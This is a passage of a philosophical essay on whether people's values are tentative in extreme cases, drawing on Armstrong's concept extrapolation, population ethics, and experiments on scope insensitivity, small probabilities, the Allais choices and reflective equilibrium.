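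Alexander's own values diverge in the same way. His morality is something like "follow all the lines at once", which is easy until West Oakland and impossible after it. He thinks utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible, works well as long as it is hard to create and destroy people. If it became easy, one version would have us create vast numbers of people and another would have us create none, and both seem awful to him.

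A commenter asked how Alexander could feel disgust at both results if he had no real moral system producing it. Another replied that an immediate reaction isn't yet a moral judgement. Someone may be much more upset by the killing of cute animals than of ugly ones, but decide on reflection that cuteness doesn't matter. In a strange enough case, the same person could react strongly and still have no considered judgement, or reach different ones depending on their mood. The second commenter seems right to me. Alexander's disgust shows that each of these worlds lacks something he cares about, but not which is worse.

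### Concepts that come apart and maps that run out

Armstrong applies the idea to concepts such as slavery, whose usual features no longer occur together in his example of willing slaves. Suppose one abolitionist objects to slavery mainly because it thwarts the slave's wishes, and another mainly because it puts one person under another's command. They would support the same laws and help the same fugitives, and neither would need to know which feature mattered more. They would disagree only about the willing slaves. The usual features of freedom also separate in this case, since a willing slave does what he wants but belongs to someone else.

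Armstrong doesn't regard every such separation as a loss. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, he writes that the traditional associations of sexuality have already separated and those of gender are separating now, but that people may think about these changes and find them perfectly acceptable. So the mechanism can operate within an ordinary lifetime.

Armstrong has also compared human preferences to directions on an imperfect map. A dying parent leaves a child an old map, a compass and the instruction to go west. The goal seems clear for a while, but neither of them knows that the world is round, and west on the compass differs slightly from geographic west. When the child reaches the edge of the map, the instruction no longer determines where to go. In Armstrong's view, most human preferences are similarly strong feelings about poorly defined things, and people can follow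 them only while their picture of the world is roughly accurate.

One of his readers replied that the child should ask why the parent wanted the journey. If the point was to reach a pot of gold a few miles away, the child should stop there. If it was to travel as far west as possible, an orbiting space station would serve the purpose. The reader is right that a reason can settle what a bare instruction leaves open. Another reader thought the instruction was never meant to apply everywhere, since Americans who told a young man in New York to go west did not expect him to keep going once he reached the West. On that view, a preference may not cover a distant case, and this is one of the senses of "tentative" in which a person has no answer.

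Values can also stop giving clear guidance when the world changes, even if nobody considers an extreme case. Armstrong's example is a communist Croat who was a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1990s. He had put his country above everything, and "his country" had meant a state, a people, a territory and a set of ideals. When Yugoslavia broke up, he could no longer be loyal to all of them. Even if his feelings were as strong as ever, he could no longer rely on them to decide which side to take.

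### Testing the argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. People form their values from ordinary cases.
2. Several different rules fit those cases about equally well.
3. These rules give very different verdicts on extreme cases.
4. Nothing else about a person favours one of the rules over the others.

If all four are true of someone, nothing about her yet settles what she values in extreme cases.

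The second premise is the most secure, because arithmetic proves it for Anna, Ben and everyone else with a high enough ceiling. The first is only partly true, because people also form their values from stories, sermons and arguments, many of which involve extremes such as eternal punishment or the end of the world. People also learn reasons along with verdicts. A child who hears that she mustn't pull the cat's tail because it hurts the cat learns a reason that would also apply to any animals on other planets.

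Reasons of this kind may favour one rule over another. If each life matters because it matters to the person living it, the trillionth life seems to count for as much as the first, which supports Anna's rule. But that rule also exposes her to the mugger, so she has to weigh her reason against her conviction that she should keep her wallet. Learning reasons doesn't always remove the conflict, but it helps her more than a list of past choices would.

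The third premise holds for some pairs of rules and fails for others. Correlations do not always weaken at the extremes. Extreme returns on the German and French stock markets tend to occur together. The American and British markets are also correlated, but their extreme returns become less likely to coincide as the threshold for counting a return as extreme rises. The same candidate can also rank first on two measures if one shared ingredient varies so widely that it outweighs everything else. Suppose one person values total happiness and another values the total number of satisfied wishes. If they compare a population of 10^20 with one of 10^40, and people in both have similarly good lives, they will both prefer the larger population because both totals grow with the number of people.

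Many moral rules don't require anyone to maximise anything. A person has the same duty to keep her promises in a galaxy of 10^50 people as in a village, so long as she knows what she promised and to whom. Alexander's argument about rules "followed to infinity" is much stronger against someone who wants as much as possible of one thing than against someone who mostly wants to keep her promises and look after her family. The second person still has to decide what to do about the mugger, but her rules don't require her to seek the largest possible payoff.

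The deepest disagreement is about the fourth premise. Human brains are much alike, so perhaps people who learn from the same examples also extend them in similar ways. Moral views have also converged on some important questions while living conditions changed enormously. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, Armstrong gives the example of the American founders, who declared that all men are created equal. They did not mean that women should vote, but he sees a fairly straight path from their words to the suffragettes. He counts this as a successful extension of a moral idea, and adds that other extensions have failed.

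In the same interview he explains that an old concept sometimes has one successor and sometimes several. He thinks the concept of mass had only one real successor when physicists learned that the speed of light is the same for all observers. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. People may have to find out separately for each moral concept whether it has one successor or several.

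Agreement on votes for women is weak evidence that people's values would converge on stranger cases. Everyone in 1776 knew women, so extending the vote to them did not require anyone to imagine a new kind of mind or a fifty-digit number. Some of the convergence may also have come from shared schooling, trade and political pressure, which could have produced it even if nothing in people's original values favoured the result. Similar brains don't guarantee similar verdicts on extreme cases either, since small differences in values can lead to large disagreements as cases get further from everyday life.

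Changing conditions have also created new disagreements. A commenter under Alexander's essay observed that technology keeps raising questions that earlier people never faced, such as how to judge factory farming. The commenter thought Jesuits and Confucians who met in China centuries ago could agree on what a prudent man was like, but doubted that such agreement would help much with modern technology. People have converged on slavery but are still far apart on animals and embryos, so the historical record doesn't support a general law of either convergence or divergence.

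Even if all four premises are true of someone, some answers may still be better than others. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Newton's formula for momentum fitted every measurement anyone had made. Einstein's would have fitted them too, because at the speed of a car the two formulas differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion. Later experiments with very fast particles showed that Einstein's was right, so it was the better formula even when the available measurements fitted both.

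An experiment like that may not be possible for values, but people can still have reasons to prefer one extension to another. When southern states began to leave the Union in 1860, American precedents did not settle how a president could respond. James Buchanan thought that secession was illegal but that he had no power to prevent it. Abraham Lincoln claimed war powers to stop it. Someone who thinks the precedents fitted both positions can still argue that Lincoln's was better because it preserved the Union or helped to end slavery.

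Alexander limits his conclusion to people who, like him, think that morality depends on human conceptions of it. Anyone who believes in moral facts independent of those conceptions, he says, should just do what is actually right. This understates the difficulty for believers in moral facts, because they still have to discover what the facts are, and much of their evidence consists of the same judgements about theft and charity that fit many different moral systems. They may therefore not know the right answer in extreme cases, where Alexander thinks there may not be one yet.

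For Armstrong's wager, the mechanism explains well how values could be solid in everyday life and tentative elsewhere, and how two people who agree about nearly everything else can disagree confidently about torture and dust specks. But it doesn't by itself imply that people who fix their values will regret it. Anna might fix her values by counting every life equally, move to a world with a trillion people, and be very glad she fixed them that way.

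## Experiments on tiny probabilities, huge numbers and second thoughts

Psychologists and economists have collected evidence relevant to Armstrong's claim that people's values are tentative in extreme cases, mostly while studying other things, such as the value of wildlife, the safety of chemical plants or how people choose between lotteries. A tentative value can show up as low confidence, unstable answers, missing answers or contradictions, and most of their experiments can detect only one of these.

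### Paying for birds

Economists often estimate what a clean lake or a flock of birds is worth to the public by asking people how much they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation. Large sums came to depend on this method after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989, because the answers could help settle how much a polluter owed.

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in two malls how much they would pay for a scheme to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds that hold waste oil. One group read that the scheme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Economists call it scope insensitivity when people offer about the same amount however much of the good they would get.

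A hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by only 10%. Few households could spare $8,000, so nobody should expect the group with 200,000 birds to offer that much. But Ben, whose concern for lives levels off at a ceiling, would value birds this way only if his ceiling were about 830 birds. He would then think saving 2,000 birds was 91% as good as saving every bird on Earth. Hardly anyone thinks that, so the number of birds probably had little effect on the answers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later suggested that people picture a single struggling, oil-soaked bird and offer an amount that matches how upset the picture makes them.

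Each shopper saw only one number of birds, so none contradicted herself. A woman who offered $80 for 2,000 birds might have offered $300 for 200,000 if the questionnaire had mentioned both numbers. If Kahneman is right, the study comes closest to showing that people who named a sum had no view about how much 200,000 birds are worth compared with 2,000.

Peter Diamond and colleagues found a similar result when they asked separate groups about wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. The amounts the groups offered to pay did not differ significantly. This test is less extreme, since the largest area is less than twice the size of the smallest.

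Richard Carson, an economist who had worked on Alaska's claim over the *Exxon Valdez*, defended the method in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He accepted that a survey can produce insensitive answers, but denied that people are generally insensitive. In his review of formal tests, most surveys found that people would pay more for more of a good, and he blamed many of the failures on poor design. Defenders of the method pointed out that the bird questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents who looked at the percentages would have seen two small numbers. The critics had clients too. Carson recorded that Desvousges, Kahneman, Diamond and others had testified for oil and chemical companies before the government panel that reviewed the method.

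Carson's evidence shows that well-designed surveys can make people notice quantity, but not that people respond to it in sensible proportion. A survey passes this kind of test if people offer more for the larger amount by a statistically significant margin, even if they offer only slightly more for a hundred times as much. More recent work has not ended the dispute. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes in Arctic Norway, and their main analysis gave an ambiguous result. An OECD review describes contingent valuation as still controversial after thousands of studies, and notes that the economist Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless" in 2012.

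Which side is right about lawsuits matters little for Armstrong's claim. If people respond to a number in one questionnaire and ignore it in another, their answers vary with the wording, which is one way a value can be tentative. However, 200,000 birds is not a very large number for population ethics, and the price a person gives depends on her income as well as her values.

### Populations of happy and miserable people

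In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2024) ran nine experiments that asked 5,776 participants to judge whole populations, without using prices. On average, participants thought a world needs more happy people than unhappy ones to be good on the whole, even if the happiness and the misery are equally intense. They also thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones.

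When populations differed in size, participants cared about both total and average welfare, which can conflict. Suppose a thousand people each have a welfare of −100, and another thousand arrive, each with a welfare of −50. The average improves from −100 to −75, but the total falls from −100,000 to −150,000 because the newcomers are suffering too. Some participants judged such additions to be an improvement. When Caviola and colleagues prompted people to reflect, the preference for the better total became stronger.

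This is fairly direct evidence of reflective disequilibrium about populations, since reflection changed some of the judgements. It is weaker evidence about which judgements reflection leads to, because a prompt to think harder may lead participants to think their first answer was wrong, and a judgement based on a sum is easier to defend to an experimenter than a feeling about averages.

One experiment used populations closer to the sizes Parfit had in mind, asking participants to compare pairs of imaginary civilisations that would each last for millions of years and differed only in size. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people responded to size more strongly when the inhabitants were miserable than when they were happy. The organisation campaigns to reduce suffering, so this interpretation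 suits its cause. But if it is correct, people's insensitivity to large numbers isn't only due to a failure to grasp them, since the same numbers had more effect when the inhabitants were miserable.

Reinstein, who organised two expert evaluations of the research for a group called the Unjournal, thought it was a strong start but wanted more work before anyone drew confident conclusions about what people in general believe. One evaluator was concerned that few participants had thought about such populations before, and that people can choose an answer on a scale without having a view. This concern might apply to any survey of this sort.

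### Very small chances

In a 1979 paper on what became known as prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people to choose between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000. The two options have the same expected value, but 72% took the gamble. When the amounts were losses, 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 5,000. People seemed to give a small chance more weight than its probability justified, which would help explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. The psychology paper *Exaggerated Risk* treats this overweighting as a standard feature of risky choice.

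Kahneman and Tversky also thought people find extreme probabilities hard to grasp, and so either ignore a highly unlikely event or give it too much weight. This warning bears more closely on Pascal's mugging. The boundary between the two reactions is uncertain, and they did not specify it in their theory. Many people on flood plains buy no insurance, apparently because they consider a flood too unlikely to worry about.

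In 1992 the two psychologists proposed a formula for the weight *w* that a typical person gives to a chance *p* of winning something:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61

A 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5%. For very small chances the weight is close to p^0.61, so the exaggeration grows without limit as the chance shrinks. One chance in a million counts as about one in 4,600. Bostrom's Pascal put the chance that the mugger would keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. That chance would count for about 1.7 million times as much as it should, so the mugger's offer would look even better than under plain expected utility.

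Kahneman and Tversky fitted the formula to chances between 1% and 99%, so we can't conclude from it that ordinary people would hand over the wallet. Another rule could match the formula over that range but treat every chance below one in a million as zero, and a person who followed it would keep her money. The data fit both rules equally well, just as everyday rescues fit both Anna's values and Ben's.

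Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, looked at smaller risks. They described a chemical plant whose chance of a fatal accident was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. People who saw only one figure judged the plant about equally dangerous whichever figure they saw, although the largest risk was a hundred times the smallest. Participants could tell such risks apart only when they had a good deal of context, including descriptions of other accidents at different points on the probability scale, so that they could draw on their own feelings about risk.

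A person may have a view about small risks that doesn't show when they are given only a number. Comparisons can help with one in a million, because some familiar dangers are about that likely. But nobody has a feeling for one in a googolplex, or knows of an event with roughly those odds to compare it with.

Two other experiments tested how people deal with rare disasters in a game. Participants faced chances as small as one in 10,000 of losing all their points and a money bonus. They mostly failed to distinguish one tiny probability from another and did not respond to the size of the loss. They avoided the risk of disaster when only one option carried it, but became strongly risk-seeking when both did, although the expected values were the same and the levels of risk were very similar.

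All of these participants read about the odds, and people who learn odds from experience often behave differently. None of the participants had to choose between a modest sure benefit and a tiny chance of a vast one, so we can't infer from these results how many people would refuse the googolplex ticket. The results do show that people's responses to small probabilities are unstable even at far less extreme odds.

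### The Allais choices

Proving that someone's values conflict requires more than evidence of insensitivity. An experimenter has to find a person whose answers can't all be right, at least by some principle, and see what she does when she notices. The best-known experiments of this kind use a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

Imagine you will draw one of 100 lottery tickets at random. You must choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

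| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and D, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both choices. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0. A is better than B only if

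u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.89 × u(1 million)

or, after subtracting 0.89 × u(1 million) from both sides, if 0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million). D is better than C only if 0.10 × u(5 million) > 0.11 × u(1 million). The two conditions contradict each other, whatever numbers a person gives to the prizes.

The table shows the source of the conflict. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever option you choose, $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Without those tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Weber's *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* states the standard view that this shared 89% chance should not affect anyone's preference. That view rests on the sure-thing principle, a form of the independence axiom.

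Allais thought it perfectly reasonable to choose A and D. On this view, the other tickets matter because they change how it feels to lose. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, whereas someone who takes D and draws it was probably going to win nothing anyway.

At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais put choices of this kind to Leonard Savage, an American statistician whose theory of rational choice included the sure-thing principle. Savage's answers violated the principle. After reconsidering, he decided that he really preferred the options his theory recommended, and wrote that he had corrected an error. He thus moved from disequilibrium to equilibrium by revising a judgement and keeping a principle. But Savage had a theory to defend, so he is a poor guide to what others would do.

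### Arguments that move people both ways

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky had 29 participants make the Allais choices, read an argument for the position they had not taken, and then choose again. People who had followed the sure-thing principle read a case for Allais, and people who had violated it read a case for Savage. Violations were the most common pattern even after participants had read the opposing argument. The choices were hypothetical, though, and 29 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

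Half a century later, economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real money. Participants chose between lotteries in an online session and earned €13.05 on average. They then saw their two Allais-type choices again, along with an argument against those choices and a reminder that there were no right or wrong answers.

At first, 60 of the 147 people violated the sure-thing principle. After reading the case for Savage, 32 of them switched to choices that respect it. Of the 87 who had respected it, 33 switched to choices that violate it after reading the case for Allais. Overall compliance barely changed, but the violations became much more regular. At the start, they were split fairly evenly between the pattern Allais defended and its reverse, which nobody has tried to justify. At the end, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed its reverse.

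The experimenters concluded that Allais was right and that a person can reasonably violate the principle. But 65 people, or 44% of the sample, changed sides after reading one short argument, with some moving in each direction. Many of them might have changed back if they had read the reply. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's answers were unstable, but weaker evidence that those who accepted either argument had settled on it.

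Some participants may have switched to please the experimenters. But that alone would not explain why 53% of those who read the argument for Savage switched to its side, compared with 36% for Allais. In a related experiment, participants who read both arguments switched about as often as those who read only one. Ordinary inconsistency is harder to rule out, because people often choose differently when they face the same lotteries twice, and the Osnabrück experiment had no group that chose again without reading an argument.

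### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid having the experimenter present an argument. They asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, whether they wanted a rule to choose between lotteries for them or preferred to choose for themselves. The rules were axioms such as transitivity. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so participants judged each rule in the abstract.

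About 85% of participants accepted each of six standard axioms. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who has chosen A over B and B over C. Only about 10% accepted these opposite rules. Participants then chose between real lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Earlier researchers had used many of these lotteries to produce violations of the axioms. People who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as people who had not.

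Finally, participants saw each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47% of 468 conflicts, they changed the choices to fit the axiom. They dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. These rates differed greatly between axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
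|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick an option from three, pick it from two | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Ignore any outcome that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
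| Independence | Keep your preference when both options are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Take the lottery with better chances of reaching each prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Most people who noticed a simple inconsistency wanted to remove it. They were much less willing to change when the rule involved mixtures of lotteries. Independence, the rule that the Allais choices violate, is one such rule.

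Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence alone on 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 24%. For the opposite rule, which hardly anyone could defend on reflection, the figures were 31% and 22%. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants may have paid less attention. But if people change their choices to fit an absurd rule as often as they do to fit independence, these changes are not much evidence that they think independence is right.

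Participants also answered puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence axiom (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often, so people with higher scores were no more likely to keep the axiom.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and gave each participant and each axiom more equal weight. Overall, people revised their choices more readily for the real axioms than for the opposites, but the difference was reliable for only two of the six axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. A new experiment with 451 people in the United States confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, although the effects were smaller. Of the 86 papers they examined, 55 had used the original study to support the idea that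 people regard violations of the axioms as mistakes, which is too broad a conclusion if it holds for only some axioms.

Bayle and colleagues suspect that people fail to see how their choices break the more complicated rules. Another possibility is that they see it and don't mind. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, looked for cases in which people have a reason not to mind, such as the wish to avoid regret. One of their problems offers the following two lotteries:

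| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only 38%, so stochastic dominance requires everyone to choose lottery 1. But if the last column comes up, anyone who chose lottery 1 wins nothing and can see that they would have won €30 with lottery 2. In an earlier experiment with a third of these amounts in pounds, 42% of 90 people chose the dominated lottery.

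Herweg and colleagues also left out the absurd rules, which critics thought had made the standard axioms look better by comparison. They called the rules "choice assistants" and let participants revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. Acceptance of the four axioms they tested now ranged from about 40% to more than 80%. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and accepted the axiom, and as intentional if the person left it unchanged and rejected the axiom. Nearly 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional. They could classify roughly half of the participants. Of these, 52% broke at least one axiom on purpose, 24% broke axioms only by mistake and 24% never broke any.

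The way an experimenter presents a principle therefore seems to matter a great deal. People mostly sided with an axiom when they saw it as an abstract rule next to its absurd opposite, and mostly rejected it when they could see what they might lose by following it. In Osnabrück, where each person read an argument about their own choices, people switched both toward and away from the axioms. These experiments also used different lotteries and axioms, so presentation may not explain the whole difference.

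In another experiment, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed 596 Cornell University students the inconsistencies in their choices about investing for retirement. Benjamin and colleagues report that the students became more consistent with almost every axiom after they reconsidered. Although the investments were hypothetical, people expect to want a coherent plan for retirement savings and may be more willing to accept help in making one.

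### Dropping the principle or the verdict

Only one of the revision experiments covered a subject that is extreme in Armstrong's sense. *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (Schönegger and Grodeck, 2022) used population ethics to study the method of reflective equilibrium. An early record of the experiment lists 600 participants, and a later version of the paper reports on 543. Participants could endorse any number of general principles about populations, and then judged particular cases that might conflict with them. When a conflict arose, they could give up the principle, change their judgement about the case, or leave the conflict unresolved.

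They were significantly more likely to give up the principle, whereas people in the Ohio lottery experiment who resolved a conflict usually kept the rule and changed their choices. People may see a choice between two cheap lotteries as a small matter on which they are happy to take advice, but a judgement about who should exist as part of their morality. They may also find it easier to give up an unfamiliar principle than to say that a repugnant outcome is acceptable. These results don't show whether verdicts about cases deserve this much trust.

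The result supports the prediction by Armstrong's critic that people would discover that their values differ from the simple model they had put forward. Participants who selected a simple principle tended to reject it after reading about its consequences. They read for a few minutes and did not live in any of the worlds described, so the experiment is evidence only about imagined cases.

These experiments also don't show that values are more tentative in extreme cases than in ordinary ones. Participants contradicted themselves over lotteries with $10 prizes, which suggests that some conflict is common at any scale. To test Armstrong's contrast, researchers would have to compare the same people's confidence and consistency in ordinary and extreme cases. The extreme stakes would still be hypothetical, because an experimenter can pay out €60 but can't create a civilisation that lasts for millions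 of years. Participants who know this may give careless answers that they would reconsider if anything depended on them.

The bird study raises a different difficulty, because someone can ignore the number of birds and still be sure of her answer. Suppose a shopper offers $80 to save 2,000 birds and $80 to save 200,000, sees both figures side by side, and gives the same answers with complete confidence a month later. An economist may think her answers absurd, but they aren't tentative. She may care about doing something for the birds and not about how many she saves.

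## How much weight judgements about extreme cases deserve

Someone can give the same confident answer about an extreme case every month and still be wrong to trust it. Several philosophers think that judgements about extreme cases deserve little weight, however firm they are. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A moral judgement earns trust if the person making it is familiar with cases of that kind and has had chances to correct her mistakes.
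2. Nobody is familiar with extreme cases, or has had chances to correct mistakes about them.
3. So if a judgement about an extreme case conflicts with a well-supported principle, people should follow the principle.

Nobody has experience of choosing between a population of 10^20 and one of 10^40, whereas a nurse who has given bad news to hundreds of families has a feel for how much to tell them and has seen what happens when she gets it wrong.

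### Which judgements philosophers distrust

R. M. Hare gave a general version of the argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He thought people get their moral intuitions from their upbringing, and that these intuitions are useful because they suit the cases people are likely to meet. A clash between an intuition and a principle in some far-fetched case is therefore weak evidence against the principle.

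John Broome's argument in *Weighing Lives* (2004) is only about numbers. He thinks even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, and he compares these philosophers to bridge-builders. Builders who worked with wood and stone could judge a span by eye because they had long experience of those materials. When they began to cross broad rivers with steel and concrete, their intuition failed and they had to turn to engineering theory.

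Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, shares Broome's doubt and illustrates it with a joke. A man at an astronomy lecture is horrified to hear that the sun will burn out in five billion years. When the lecturer repeats the figure, he relaxes, because he had thought she said five million. Huemer thinks we imagine the two numbers in much the same way. In *Revisionary intuitionism* (2008), he recommends giving abstract, formal intuitions about value more weight than most intuitions about concrete situations.

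The psychologist Joshua Greene distrusts intuitions about all "unfamiliar problems", meaning problems people have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill reconstructs Greene's argument in the lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*. Moral judgements that people don't infer from anything else come indirectly from fast mental processes, which trade some accuracy for speed and are accurate enough for a limited range of everyday purposes. We can therefore expect them to go wrong outside that range, just as a rough sense of how objects move is good enough for pushing a cart but not for predicting the orbit of Mars.

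Broome's doubts don't apply to Armstrong's willing slaves, because a single willing slave is enough to raise the problem, but Greene's doubts do apply, because nobody has met a being created to want slavery.

### Whether large numbers are the trouble

In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) answers Broome, Huemer, Greene and others. He discussed several of these replies in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks Huemer's joke depends on our attitudes to time. People who care less about the distant future will find both dates too remote to worry about, and people who care equally about all times will find both equally bad. When the numbers are deaths, the difference is obvious. Mogensen would be far more alarmed by a coming war that would kill five billion people than by one that would kill five million. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that he would have a selfish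 reason for this, because the larger war would probably kill him too.

Broome suggested that people resist the theory of evolution because they can't grasp how much time natural selection has had. Mogensen replied that people who thought no amount of time was enough would have no reason to argue about the age of the Earth. Yet Lord Kelvin's low estimate was a well-known objection to Darwin in the nineteenth century, and many creationists still dispute the accepted age.

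Wiblin offered a different explanation of why people ignore numbers, using a case from T. M. Scanlon. Equipment at a television station has fallen on a man called Jones and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we should free him however many viewers are watching. Wiblin suspects that they picture one viewer and one victim, try to add 500 million viewers, and end up picturing one viewer again. Because the picture hasn't changed, they conclude that no number of viewers could matter.

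Mogensen objected that people who thought this way would see no reason to save five lives instead of one. But people don't need to picture anyone to know that saving five is better. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, points out that we can be sure seven billion mild pains are worse than a hundred thousand, because more pain is worse if nothing else differs. This rule can't settle the choice about Jones, because his agony is very different from the viewers' disappointment, so people may rely on what they picture instead.

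Wiblin calls himself a sceptic about any number from two upwards. If he is right, people's judgements become unreliable well before the numbers are large. The study of wilderness areas supports him, since people offered about the same amount to protect one, two or three areas out of 57.

### Pummer's hangnails

Pummer accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can imagine very large numbers, and asks what people would think if they could. His example compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with a minute of mild hangnail pain for each of a great many people. Many people feel sure that no number of hangnails would be worse than the torture.

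Pummer starts with amounts that people can imagine. For example, we can picture 525,000 minutes of hangnail pain as one person having it continuously for about a year. The torture seems worse than 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of this pain. Pummer argues that if our verdict would change at some number of years, we should become less confident as we approached it. Many of us don't, so we have some reason to think we would give the same verdict about any number, even if our imagination were much better.

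This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who add up pains would show the same steady confidence. Suppose a woman thinks that 10,000 hangnails are exactly as bad as one second of torture. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so she thinks it would take 630 billion hangnails, or about 1.2 million years of them, to match two years of torture. At 128 years she is about 0.01% of the way there. Pummer suggests that some football fans can picture everyone in a crowded stadium, but even 50,000 people with a year of hangnails each would take her only about 4% of the way. Similarly, seeing no difference after 4, 8 or 128 drops of water fall into an empty bath doesn't show that it will never overflow.

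Pummer considers a rival argument that starts from similar figures. If 10,000 hangnails are worse than one second of torture, perhaps 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on up to two years. He replies that many people lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. Their doubt is better evidence for his view, because people can still imagine the numbers involved. At that rate, a minute of torture corresponds to 600,000 hangnails, only slightly more than a year of them, so people who think the minute is worse are not failing to imagine billions. They may, however, think that a continuous minute of agony is more than sixty times as bad as a second, which is compatible with adding up the pains of different people.

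Pummer claims only that people who have these intuitions have some reason to trust them. He doesn't say how strong that reason is compared with the arguments on the other side. But he is right that the sceptics have more to prove, because our failure to imagine a billion hangnails doesn't show that we would change our minds if we could imagine them.

### Familiarity, correction and principles

Familiarity with a practice doesn't guarantee good moral judgement about it. Many slave owners saw little wrong with slavery despite a lifetime's experience of it. An unfamiliar case can also expose a mistake in how people judge a familiar one. *Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2017) describes Alastair Norcross's story about Fred, who can enjoy chocolate only after taking an extract from the glands of puppies he has tortured. Most readers condemn Fred, and Norcross then asks how people who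 buy factory-farmed meat for its taste differ from him. Fred's case is unfamiliar, but it may be easier to judge than one's own eating habits.

Everyday moral judgements also get much less correction than engineering judgements. A builder who misjudges a span finds out when the bridge falls. Someone who treats a friend badly may learn of it from the friend, but a farm animal can't complain in words, and deciding whether a result is bad takes another moral judgement.

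The principles that are supposed to replace judgements about extreme cases also go beyond our experience. Engineers could test their theory of steel with loads and models before they relied on it, but nobody has tested the principle of maximising total happiness on a population of 10^20. The everyday rescues that support this principle fit Ben's values, which have a ceiling, about as well as they fit Anna's. Extending Anna's principle to a trillion lives goes as far beyond her experience as trusting her horror at the result.

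Butterfill extends Greene's argument from judgements about particular cases to debatable moral principles, and concludes that neither can serve as a premise when the aim is knowledge. He also thinks it would be hard to apply reflective equilibrium only to familiar situations, because we are not in a position to know which situations are unfamiliar. He lists several replies to the argument, including Peter Railton's attempt to show that fast processes need not be unreliable in new circumstances.

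Huemer would say that some principles don't depend on everyday cases. A person can see that "better" is transitive without picturing any particular options. This is a good reason to trust transitivity at any scale, but a much weaker reason to trust the principle that each additional happy life adds as much value as the first, which people who fully understand it still dispute. So the advice to follow the principle is sound only if the principle has support beyond the everyday cases it fits.

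### What unrealistic cases can isolate

Philosophers who use outlandish examples reply that such cases can separate things that always occur together in real life. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, describes how Judith Thomson changed one detail at a time in stories about a runaway trolley, to test whether it matters who turns the trolley, the driver or a bystander, and whether it matters if someone kills a person or lets him die. The Repugnant Conclusion similarly separates the size of a population from how well its members' lives go, whereas real populations also differ in many other ways, such as their history and government.

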